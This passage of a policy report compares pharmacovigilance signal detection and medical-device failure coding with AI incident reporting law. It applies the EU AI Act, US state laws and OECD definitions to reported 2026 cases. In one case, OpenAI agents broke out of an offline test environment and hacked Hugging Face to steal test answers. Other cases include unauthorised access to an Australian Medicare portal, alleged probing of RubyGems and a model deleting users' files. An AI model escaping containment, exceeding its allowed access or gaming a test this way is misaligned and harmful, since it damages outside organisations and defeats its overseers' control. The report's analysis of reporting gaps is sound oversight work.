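| Stratified total | 20 | 20 | 0 | −0.70 |

The stratified result hides the signal in country A. If investigators saw it, they would know where to look for the cause, which might be a different dose, a faulty batch or a local reporting habit. A similar pattern appeared by age for the antibiotic ceftriaxone. Fusaroli and colleagues found 297 reports of hepatitis in VigiBase, fewer than the 350 expected, but among patients over 85 they found 31, more than the 13 expected. Hepatitis is now on the drug's label.

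Analyzing each country's reports separately also prevents the false signals that arise when countries code the same event differently. But each group then has fewer reports, and testing many groups makes chance findings more likely. The AI Incident Database would have too few incidents from most countries for this kind of analysis.

### From potential to confirmed signals

After detecting a potential signal, regulators decide whether it deserves further analysis. EMA divides this decision into two steps, validation and confirmation. In 2025, EMA's team reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, covering 995 active substances. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, of which EMA had validated 33 and national authorities 27. EMA therefore carried out about 36 detailed reviews for each signal it validated that reached the committee.

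This is only a rough measure of precision. Some potential signals came from sources such as the scientific literature, and a signal that staff reviewed in December might not reach the committee until the next year. The figure also cannot be compared with the 7.2 evaluations per early warning in the 2010 study, which counted any important reaction that regulators later added to the product information. Many changes to product information come from periodic safety reviews, not from the signal process.

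EudraVigilance data formed part of the evidence for about 85% of the 60 confirmed signals, although the first hint of a problem may have come from elsewhere. The 1,201 reviews a year are a considerable workload, at about five every working day. An AI incident office would need reviewers to investigate alerts as well as software to generate them.

### Easy statistics on open data

Anyone can download FAERS data and calculate a PRR. In *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) describe an exponential increase in published studies of this kind. They warn that poor reporting and misinterpretation have caused unjustified alarm and buried real signals in noise. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) name large language models as another cause of the increase, and criticise studies that infer causation from disproportionality analysis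 alone.

Some of the strongest statistical associations in VigiBase do not reflect side effects. Lanadelumab has 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema against 0.6 expected, but the drug treats this inherited swelling disorder. There was one report of autism with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine up to 1998, then 42 in 1999 against 0.4 expected, after a fraudulent paper claimed a link.

The cancer drug docetaxel has 886 reports of anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, against 101 expected. In 95% of them, the same seven complaints appear together, including hair loss, pain and emotional distress. Fusaroli and colleagues think these reports probably came from a single lawsuit. When reports with that combination were excluded, 67 reports of anhedonia remained, against 97 expected. AI companies also face lawsuits with many plaintiffs, and a law firm that filed an incident report for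 each client could create a similar signal.

Researchers sometimes try to make a result more convincing by requiring several statistics to agree. *Post-marketing safety surveillance and signal characterization of the novel dissociative steroid Vamorolone*, a 2026 study, required each drug-event pair to pass four tests and described disproportionality analysis as the "established gold standard" for databases like FAERS. Requiring agreement reduces chance findings, but all four tests use the same reports, so they share any bias in them. The study compared vamorolone with everything in FAERS. Patients who take vamorolone have Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle disease that mostly affects boys, so an event reported unusually often could reflect their illness or age.

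Researchers can also analyse the same question in many ways. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* mentions several families of statistics, each of which analysts can combine with subgroups, stratification or adjustment. Someone who tries enough combinations may find a signal by chance and publish only that result.

Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues wrote the READUS-PV guideline in response to these problems. It sets out how researchers should report a disproportionality analysis so that readers can judge the choices behind it. Such a guideline makes weak studies easier to recognise but cannot stop anyone from publishing them. Organisations that open AI incident data to the public could adopt similar rules before anyone uses the data to rank chatbots by how dangerous they are.

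### A fair test on AI incidents

A disproportionality analysis of AI incident data would test whether a product had an unusual share of one kind of failure. No such analysis is well known, although someone may have run one. The self-driving comparison by Abraham and colleagues instead tested whether two counts rose and fell together.

To test that, researchers would need a reference set of known AI failures. Each entry would pair a specific product version with a failure, such as a health app that gives wrong doses after an update. Proof of the failure would have to come from outside the incident database, for example from an official investigation or an engineer who reproduced the fault. Otherwise, researchers would use the same reports to find the signal and to confirm it.

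Each entry would also need the date when the failure became publicly known, so that the test counted only earlier reports, and the date when the developer fixed it. A drug's side effect remains a risk for as long as people take the drug, but a developer can remove a software fault in a day, and an alert after that would be out of date.

The set should also include pairs that someone has tested without finding a problem. These are easier to obtain for AI than for drugs, because researchers can run a model thousands of times on the relevant requests. They could then identify many false alarms directly, instead of treating every unlisted pair as a false alarm.

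Experts may still disagree about which entries belong in the set. Ball and colleagues describe a study in which three adjudicators judged whether a drug was at least a possible cause of the event in each report. All three agreed on only 61% of reports, and even three people choosing at random would agree on at least 25% of them. For AI failures, several experts should independently decide which entries belong before they see any statistics.

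To estimate a sensitivity of about 50% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need roughly 96 known failures. These should include failures with few or no reports, since leaving them out would make the method look more sensitive than it is. In a database as small as the AI Incident Database, most failures would probably have fewer than the three reports that the usual rules require. A large developer's complaint records would be a better place to start, because they could contain thousands of reports about each version. The developer could compare its own products and versions, but would need other companies' records to find a fault that all of its models share.

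## AI failures recorded in medical device databases

AI medical devices already have an international coding scheme for their failures. Software that reads scans or identifies bacteria usually counts as a medical device, so its manufacturer has to report serious failures, just as a pacemaker manufacturer does. Regulators code these reports with a terminology from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The number of these products is growing quickly. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* puts the number of AI-enabled devices authorised by FDA at just over 1,500.

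### Separate codes for the problem, the cause and the harm

MedDRA mainly describes what happened to the patient. A device report also has to describe what the device did, which part was involved and what the manufacturer found when it investigated. IMDRF has a separate list of codes for each of these.

The IMDRF (2026) guide to choosing terms includes an example about AI software that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays for priority review. The software failed to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Treatment started late, and the patient needed intensive care. The investigation found that the training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The software had misclassified patterns common in COPD as normal variation.

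| List | Question | Codes for the missed pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Device problem (A) | What went wrong with the device? | False negative result |
| Component (G) | Which part was involved? | Computer software |
| Signs, symptoms or conditions (E) | What condition did the patient have as a result? | Pneumonia |
| Health impact (F) | What were the consequences? | Misdiagnosis; delayed diagnosis; delayed treatment; disease progression; exacerbation of an existing condition |
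| Type of investigation (B) | How did the manufacturer investigate? | Review of the event log; analysis of information from the user |
| Findings (C) | What did it find? | AI training or validation problem |
| Conclusion (D) | What was the root cause? | Cause traced to AI training or validation |

If the report had only a code for the patient's condition, it would look like any other report of pneumonia. With separate code lists, an analyst can search for every false negative, whatever caused it, or for every training problem, whether it led to a missed disease or a false alarm. A search for delayed diagnoses would return this case along with delays caused by a broken scanner.

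The scheme's terms for signs, symptoms and conditions match a subset of MedDRA's, with some exceptions. IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026) reports that a joint group with MedDRA's maintainers has now also linked the top two levels of the device problem list to MedDRA.

Coders could still disagree about the example. The guide tells them not to record conditions that the patient had before the event, and this patient had pneumonia before the software missed it. A strict coder might therefore record only the consequences of the delay. The codes also omit two useful facts: the patient was admitted to intensive care, and the fault first appeared in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. An analyst looking for faults introduced by updates would have to read the narratives.

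The two AI codes in the example also overlap. CISMeF, a French catalogue of medical terms, defines the finding *Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified* as a problem associated with training or validation. It defines the conclusion *Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process* as a problem traced to the process or data used for either. A coder who chooses one will usually choose the other, so the second code adds little information.

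### Rules for choosing terms

IMDRF tells coders to read each term's full definition and pick the most specific term that fits. A false positive test result therefore goes under "False Positive Result" instead of the broader term for incorrect readings.

Coders should not record a device's normal behaviour as a fault. If a freshly charged device sounds a low-battery alarm and shuts down, the coder records the early loss of charge and the shutdown, but not the alarm, because the alarm worked. Coders should also leave out any harm that they cannot confirm was related to the device. Drug reporting accepts suspected links, which produces more false leads but gives regulators an earlier chance to notice an unexpected reaction.

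Every report should have at least one code from each of the seven lists. If the reporter doesn't know the answer, or no term fits, the coder uses a code for that situation. Readers can then tell missing knowledge from a field someone forgot to fill in. Coders who regularly find no suitable term can ask IMDRF for a new one.

Many countries use IMDRF's coding scheme. According to the consultancy Casus Consulting, European serious incident reports must include its device problem codes, and Citeline's *Adverse Event Codes From IMDRF Now Used By FDA’s eMDR System* reports that FDA's electronic system accepts them. But regulators can apply the same code differently. IMDRF uses the code "No Apparent Adverse Event" in an example where a patient died after a defibrillator had worked correctly. FDA reserves that code for its own staff, because an event that fits it is not reportable.

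### When nobody knows the cause yet

A hospital that reports that software missed a case of pneumonia can't know what was in the software's training data. If the form required a cause straight away, the hospital would have to guess, as annotators often do when they rely on news stories to assign a technical fault to an AI incident.

IMDRF avoids this by letting the codes change. The first report can use codes to state that the manufacturer has not yet chosen a method of investigation, that results are pending, and that no conclusion is available. Manufacturers replace these codes in follow-up reports and cannot use them in the final report. In one example, a ventilator was "inoperative" for unknown reasons, so the first report included a code for insufficient information. When the manufacturer learned that the ventilator had been restarting endlessly, it replaced that code with "Failure to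 Power Up".

Device problem codes must still describe what people observed at the time of the event, even after the investigation. If a manufacturer later blames the user for a false negative, the false negative stays in the record. In a scheme with a single category, the manufacturer's explanation could replace the original description.

A cause can be added later only if someone can find it. In IMDRF's example of a dialysis machine that failed to detect air in a line, the manufacturer received neither the device nor its logs, and the final code was "Cause Not Established". An AI developer can rerun a case without getting a device back, but only if it has kept the records. Investigations also take time, so a count of AI training problems will be too low for the most recent months.

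### AI devices in FDA's database

The FDA collects device reports in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the database captures problems with AI.

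One dataset links 943 reports to 823 devices that FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023 and includes on its list of AI-enabled devices. It includes reports about products that contain AI, whether or not the AI failed. In one report, for example, the user of a blood glucose monitor had used an expired test strip.

Two products account for 63% of the reports. A bioMérieux system that identifies microorganisms has 319, mostly about misidentifications, and DarioHealth's glucose monitor has 275, mostly about incorrect readings. Babic and colleagues' table shows 776 reports, or 82%, in the four largest product codes. This contradicts their statement that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, because four devices cannot have more reports than the four largest codes. The researchers caution against treating the bioMérieux or DarioHealth product as unusually dangerous, since they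 had no data on use and the companies may report more diligently.

Many reports lacked basic information, and the gaps were larger than for medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

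The counts in the second row, 610 of 943, come to 65% rather than 73%, but 65% is still well above the general figure. Missing locations are a particular problem for AI because software that works well in one hospital may do badly with another hospital's patients. Manufacturers could not always fill the gaps. DarioHealth wrote in one report that the user had refused to help troubleshoot the device.

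MAUDE also labels 857 of the 943 reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, but one caller said the death was unrelated and the other gave no indication that the device was involved. IMDRF's list has a code for this situation, "Death Not Related to Reported Adverse Event".

In another case, a patient received a negative result from a heart analysis by HeartFlow, then developed serious chest pain, and a scan showed the result had been wrong. HeartFlow traced the mistake to a human analyst. Babic and colleagues consider the label "injury" inaccurate because the software was not at fault. But FDA's rules include user error among the possible factors in a reportable event, so "injury" could correctly describe the outcome without attributing it to the software. Separate codes would let the report record the false negative, the injury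 and the analyst's mistake.

Babic and colleagues recommend independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. That would make the reported causes more reliable, but regulators would receive the first warning later. An investigator could use IMDRF's system of updates to correct the codes without delaying the initial report.

For most of the study period, coders had no specific code for a fault in AI training. Oracle's *IMDRF/FDA codes updates* lists both AI cause codes among those added in March 2022. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well those codes work.

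### Problems that no single report can show

A device can become less accurate even if its software never changes. Babic and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes, from concept drift, in which the relationship between patients' characteristics and their health changes. Neither counts as an adverse event, so nobody can report the shift or drift itself to MAUDE.

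Suppose X-ray software misses 50 of every 1,000 pneumonia cases, and this rises to 100 after a hospital starts treating more elderly patients. The hospital could report any missed case as a false negative, but the individual reports would look the same before and after the change. To notice the increase, someone would have to know how many cases the software had checked. The code for a training problem doesn't quite fit either, since the training data may have represented the hospital's original patients well.

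Probabilities cause similar difficulties. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly. Babic and colleagues describe a device that gives the same 80% estimate for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have the disease. The device is clearly miscalibrated, but no individual patient's result proves it.

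Biased performance fits the terminology better, as the chest X-ray example shows, but only after an investigation has compared patient groups. A single report cannot show, for example, that a skin cancer detector raises more false alarms for people with pale skin.

Overreliance is harder to classify. If a radiologist trusts the software and barely looks at an X-ray it did not flag, a coder could record a false negative, a usage problem or both. The usage category could also include the expired test strip, so a count of usage problems would not measure how often doctors relied too much on the software. Babic and colleagues found that MAUDE does not track how human factors and AI interact. They point out that a device could cause wrong diagnoses without malfunctioning if it gave a correct answer in a form that many users misread, such as the logarithm of the odds.

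Under one proposal, manufacturers would send FDA quarterly updates on major changes to the training data or to the conditions in which people use the device. They would also compare results for similar patients and for different demographic groups. These updates could reveal a decline in performance before anyone reports an injury, although a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed.

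### Combining American and European records

Ren, Zheng and colleagues used the shared terminology to combine US and European records in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They studied 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched MAUDE and the websites where regulators in 18 European countries publish manufacturers' safety notices.

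Researchers used a public mapping to convert FDA's problem codes to IMDRF's. The European notices needed manual coding, so two researchers independently sorted 179 distinct notices into IMDRF's broad problem categories. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, though they chose among only 27 categories.

Software problems affected 38 devices, usage problems 31 and incorrect output 26. Twelve of the devices with usage problems had been recalled. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that usage problems were associated with about three times the rate of recall (hazard ratio 3.33). The 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are also compatible with no association. The result for reports with insufficient information was similar. Manufacturers issue European notices to announce corrective action, so some notices may also describe the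 recall they seem to predict.

The researchers found no matching record in either source for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that had been recalled. Even a perfect analysis of these coded records would have given no warning of those 22 recalls.

### How regulators have responded

IMDRF received 380 requests for its 2026 update and accepted 128, including 43 changes to the device problem list. All 43 modified existing terms, including the general category for software, according to the release notes (IMDRF, 2026). The update added no device problem term for drift or any other AI failure.

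Regulators are also considering ways to monitor AI devices without waiting for someone to report an injury. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft for manufacturers, covers monitoring and performance in real use but does not commit countries to the same rules. In Britain, MHRA's *AI Airlock AI In Vitro Diagnostics Simulation Report* describes a workshop on diagnostic AI that aimed, among other things, to find practical ways to regulate drift monitoring and retraining after release. MHRA has also told manufacturers that harm from medical software is most likely to be indirect, according to Citeline's *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events*. The missed pneumonia is an example, since the software delayed treatment without ever touching the patient.

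## What the law makes reportable, tested on the incidents of 2026

Most AI systems are not medical devices, so device law does not require anyone to report their failures. The laws that cover them are new and set different reporting thresholds. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, and lawyers still disagree about whether any law required OpenAI to report the incident. Drug companies have clearer rules because regulators agreed decades ago on which reactions are serious, how quickly companies must report them and what a report must contain.

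### What drug regulators agreed

A 1994 ICH guideline defines a reaction as serious if the patient dies, is in danger of dying, has to enter hospital or stay there longer, or suffers a significant or lasting disability. Birth defects also count. Companies must use medical judgement to include other important events, such as a seizure that a doctor treats at home.

Whether a reaction is "serious" depends on set criteria, not on how severe it is. A severe headache usually meets none of them, but a brief faint does if doctors admit the patient to hospital because of it. A reaction counts as life-threatening only if the patient was in danger at the time, not if a worse form of it could have been fatal. Most near misses also stay out of the fast reporting channel. Under EU guidance, a company that learns of a medication error that caused no reaction does not file a case report, but covers such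 errors in its periodic safety reviews.

A valid report needs four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. A pharmacist's report that a 52-year-old woman developed liver failure while taking a named medicine has all four. A doctor's remark that "some patients get a rash" is not a valid report because no patient is identifiable. The reporter doesn't have to show that the medicine was the cause, since a spontaneous report already implies a suspicion. Once anyone working for the company has the four elements, the company has 15 calendar days to report a serious case and can add missing details later.

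The 15-day deadline covers different reactions in different places. FDA applies it to reactions that are both serious and unexpected, meaning not already described on the label. The EU applies it to all serious reactions and allows 90 days for the rest. These differences matter little because the criteria for seriousness are the same. The current version of E2B, the electronic format for case reports, has a separate field for each criterion, which the sender completes for every event. An analyst in either place can therefore find the cases that involved death or hospitalization, whichever rule required the report.

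E2B also allows local requirements. FDA, for example, adds fields for the patient's race and ethnicity, and Europe and Japan add fields of their own. The shared core stays the same, so a company can report one case to several agencies without starting again. When a report reaches EudraVigilance, the sender gets an electronic acknowledgement showing whether it passed the system's checks.

### What the AI laws require

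The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Two articles of the Act require companies to report such incidents. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, known as models with systemic risk. They must report incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and "as appropriate" to national authorities (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must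 remain under human direction’*).

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A practical guide, *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, explains that providers must report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most serious categories. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes the draft guidance and standard template that the Commission put out for consultation in autumn 2025.

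Article 73's duty to report incidents probably has little practical effect yet. The duty to assess how the Act's listed high-risk systems affect fundamental rights starts on 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The reporting duty depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is unlikely to bind these systems any earlier.

Three US states have laws for developers of frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, and the highest threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring,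 in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, even if no one is injured.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, base the duty to report on illegal content rather than injury. A provider that discovers such content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

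| Rule | What triggers a report | Near misses | Deadline | Recipient | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Not reportable | Without undue delay | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Commission template |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Not reportable | 15, 10 or 2 days | Authority in the country where it happened | Draft template |
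| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Only some cases of deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | State emergency office | Date and short summary |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition | Same | 72 hours, from 2027 | State authorities | Similar |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition | Same | 72 hours, from 2027 | State authorities | Similar |
| China's interim measures | Illegal content, or illegal use by a customer | Content can count without an injury | No fixed number of days | Relevant authorities | No standard form |
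| OECD definition | Harm from the development, use or malfunction of AI | Separate category, "hazard" | None | None | 29 voluntary criteria |

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the deadlines for the three states. The OECD cannot require reports, but its definition matters because governments can adopt it.

The reporting thresholds differ widely. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the person who takes it dies. That would be an incident under the OECD definition and a serious incident under the EU definition. It would not be reportable under California's SB 53, which covers a single death only if it results from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control over the model. If the person noticed the mistake in time, the OECD could call the event a hazard, but neither EU article nor SB 53 would require a report.

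### Near misses and the EU's code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI has signed it in full. The code goes further than the Act in two ways that matter for the incidents of 2026.

First, it has fixed deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives them as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident has no separate category for cybersecurity.

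The code also mentions near misses, which the Act does not. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds that developers have to consider them when they identify risks, when they decide whether their safety framework still works, and when they update their report on a model. A developer may therefore have to rewrite its safety documents because of a near miss without sending anyone an incident report.

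Drug companies also report harmless medication errors more slowly than serious reactions, but regulators eventually see them in the periodic reviews. The equivalent for AI would be a regular summary of near misses. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for many events, including ones like the July breach, because it is less of a burden on companies and lets them deal with the problem first. A company could send a short notice immediately if writing the full report would slow its response.

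The code also addresses the fear of legal consequences, a reason health professionals give for not reporting. Signatories recognise that a report of a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis quotes it. FDA's form for drug companies includes a similar statement. Neither statement prevents a regulator from investigating what the company reported.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

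Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena explain that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it had turned off some of the usual safeguards and put them in an environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

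The public therefore first learned of the breach from the company that suffered it. OpenAI also reported it to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In the autumn, The Next Web reported that California's attorney general was investigating and that 15 US states had demanded that evidence be preserved.

California's reporting law may not have applied at all. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, which leaves only the category for deception. Arnold and Llerena go through that category's conditions. The agents used stolen answers in their developer's test, which could count as deceiving the developer, but they may have used every means available without trying to hide anything. The test was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company, so the exception for deliberate tests probably doesn't apply. The hardest condition to meet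 is a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A break-in with no injuries is far less serious than 50 deaths, and almost any improvement in an AI system's abilities could be said to raise the risk a little.

A company would have to investigate before it could answer these questions, and Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce such information. A drug company, by contrast, reports a suspected reaction when it has the four elements, even if it later concludes that the medicine did not cause the reaction.

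New York and Illinois use the same definition, so shortening the deadline to 72 hours would not have helped. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout by an AI agent so far has clearly met that definition.

### Two readings of the EU duty

One of the two separate legal questions raised by the EU duty is whether the harm was serious enough. Fischer and Presta give the narrow reading, that the breach caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, did not infringe fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. They link to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) for this view. But according to that article's subtitle, the breach "was reportable under the EU AI Act", though future incidents may not be. The article is therefore poor support for the claim that the Act did not cover this breach.

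The Commission's guidelines give the broader reading some official support because they count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding. The definition itself might also cover a breach that exposed Europeans' personal data, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. That would depend on what the agents obtained, and Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data.

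The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He considers it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting the agent into service.

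A Commission official, speaking anonymously, gave Euronews the opposite view. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the breach to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The text of the exemption can be read either way. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which seems to support the Commission's position. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents offline.

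The argument that the models were not yet on the market is also weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a 12 July entry in its monitor, describes damage by that model to users around the world, so some of the public had it before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. A lawyer would still need to know whether the release came before the attack, and whether a version with its safeguards turned off counts as the same model.

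OpenAI's report to the AI Office does not show that the Act required one, since a company may report as a precaution. The code of practice gives a firmer basis for requiring a report. OpenAI had agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and an attack on another company's systems fits that description better than it fits any of the four outcomes in the Act. But the dispute over testing also affects the code, because the code exists to help companies comply with the Act.

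Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission's inquiry, which also covers intrusions by an Anthropic model into three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the AI Office considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and formally requested more. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. A standard form could have collected the first two answers at the start.

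### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online software registry. In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered weakness. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit anything.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article is more cautious and acknowledges that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since it had reported the much graver breach at Hugging Face.

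Here the dispute is about facts as well as law. If OpenAI is right, there was nothing to report because its agents used a public service in an ordinary way. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack, but no published account establishes serious harm. The OECD could then class the event as a hazard, and it would probably not be a serious incident under the Act. Under the code, someone would have to decide whether an attempted breach counts as a breach.

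Drug reporting separates the decision about whether a report is valid from the decision about whether the event was serious, while the AI laws combine them. The researchers' account identifies who is reporting, who was affected, which product they suspect and what they think it did. These match the four elements of a valid drug report, so by analogy the account would qualify even though the manufacturer disputes it. Seriousness would be assessed next, and in the EU even a non-serious drug reaction has to be reported within 90 days. Under the AI Act, an event that falls below the seriousness threshold may leave no official record.

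A company's first label for an event can determine where the report goes. In a related case, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web reports that OpenAI treated this as misalignment, meaning that a model had behaved in ways its developer did not intend, and treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident. The Hugging Face case got the usual security response, while the wiki case went to the company's research process. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki case for weeks before it became public.

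Sources conflict over whether OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission about the wiki. Hennis writes that it did, but Euractiv, which had questioned the Commission directly, writes that it did not. Euractiv is the stronger source, and Hennis may have linked the Hugging Face report to the wrong event.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. A voluntary framework can cover events that fall below every legal threshold, but the company decides what to include.

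### The Australian Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, a government agency, publishes online statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) describes how the government learned of the portal breach.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI model gains unauthorised access |
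| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

The model had reached four government systems in all. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's dates for the access and the email are 84 days apart. If OpenAI noticed the access on 15 August, it took about 58 days to notice and another 26 to tell anyone in the government.

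From the same assumed date, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 18 August, a five-day deadline on 20 August and a 15-day deadline on 30 August. OpenAI would have missed all three. None would have shortened the first 58 days, because each deadline runs from when the company learns of the event. Only better monitoring shortens the delay before that. Similarly, Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police but only nine more to notify the police, so a reporting deadline would have made little difference.

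*How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which OpenAI published on 28 September, explains the second delay and apologises for the unauthorised access and the company's response. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed report, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Drug law does not let companies wait for a finished investigation before they report. By mid-August OpenAI knew which organisation was affected, which model was involved and roughly what the model had done, which was enough for a first report with details to follow.

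The receiving side also lost time. The email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and after reading it they took four days to tell the cybersecurity agency. A law that names the recipient would help, as would a system that acknowledges each report, like EudraVigilance's.

No AI incident law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* did not count Australia among the jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting in July 2025. The EU duty is limited to the EU, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the access affected people there. The deception category in California's law raises the same doubts here as it did for Hugging Face, and a report under it would have gone to California anyway.

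### How the same events fare under each definition

The author applied the definitions to the published accounts of the three events. No regulator has confirmed these classifications.

| Definition | Hugging Face | RubyGems | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident, if a breach counts as harm to property | Hazard, if the researchers are right | Incident or hazard |
| Serious incident, EU AI Act | Disputed | Probably not | Probably not |
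| Serious cybersecurity breach, EU code | Yes, if the code covers escapes from tests | Unclear | Right kind of event, but outside the EU |
| Critical safety incident, US states | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

The OECD row is uncertain because the definition was written for injuries, rights and damage, and an intrusion that copies data does not clearly fit. GPT-5.6 Sol's deletion of users' files is easier to classify. The OECD's monitor labelled it an incident because the model had directly harmed users and their businesses. It might also be a serious incident under the EU Act if deleted databases amount to serious harm to property. The exemption for testing would not apply because customers were already using the model. In California it would not count unless the losses exceeded $1 billion, since lost files are not a bodily injury.

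A regulator in Sacramento could therefore have no reports for 2026 while the AI Office had one from OpenAI and the OECD had several entries. An analyst who compared the three totals would be measuring differences in what each system counts as an incident.

### Fields, thresholds and codes

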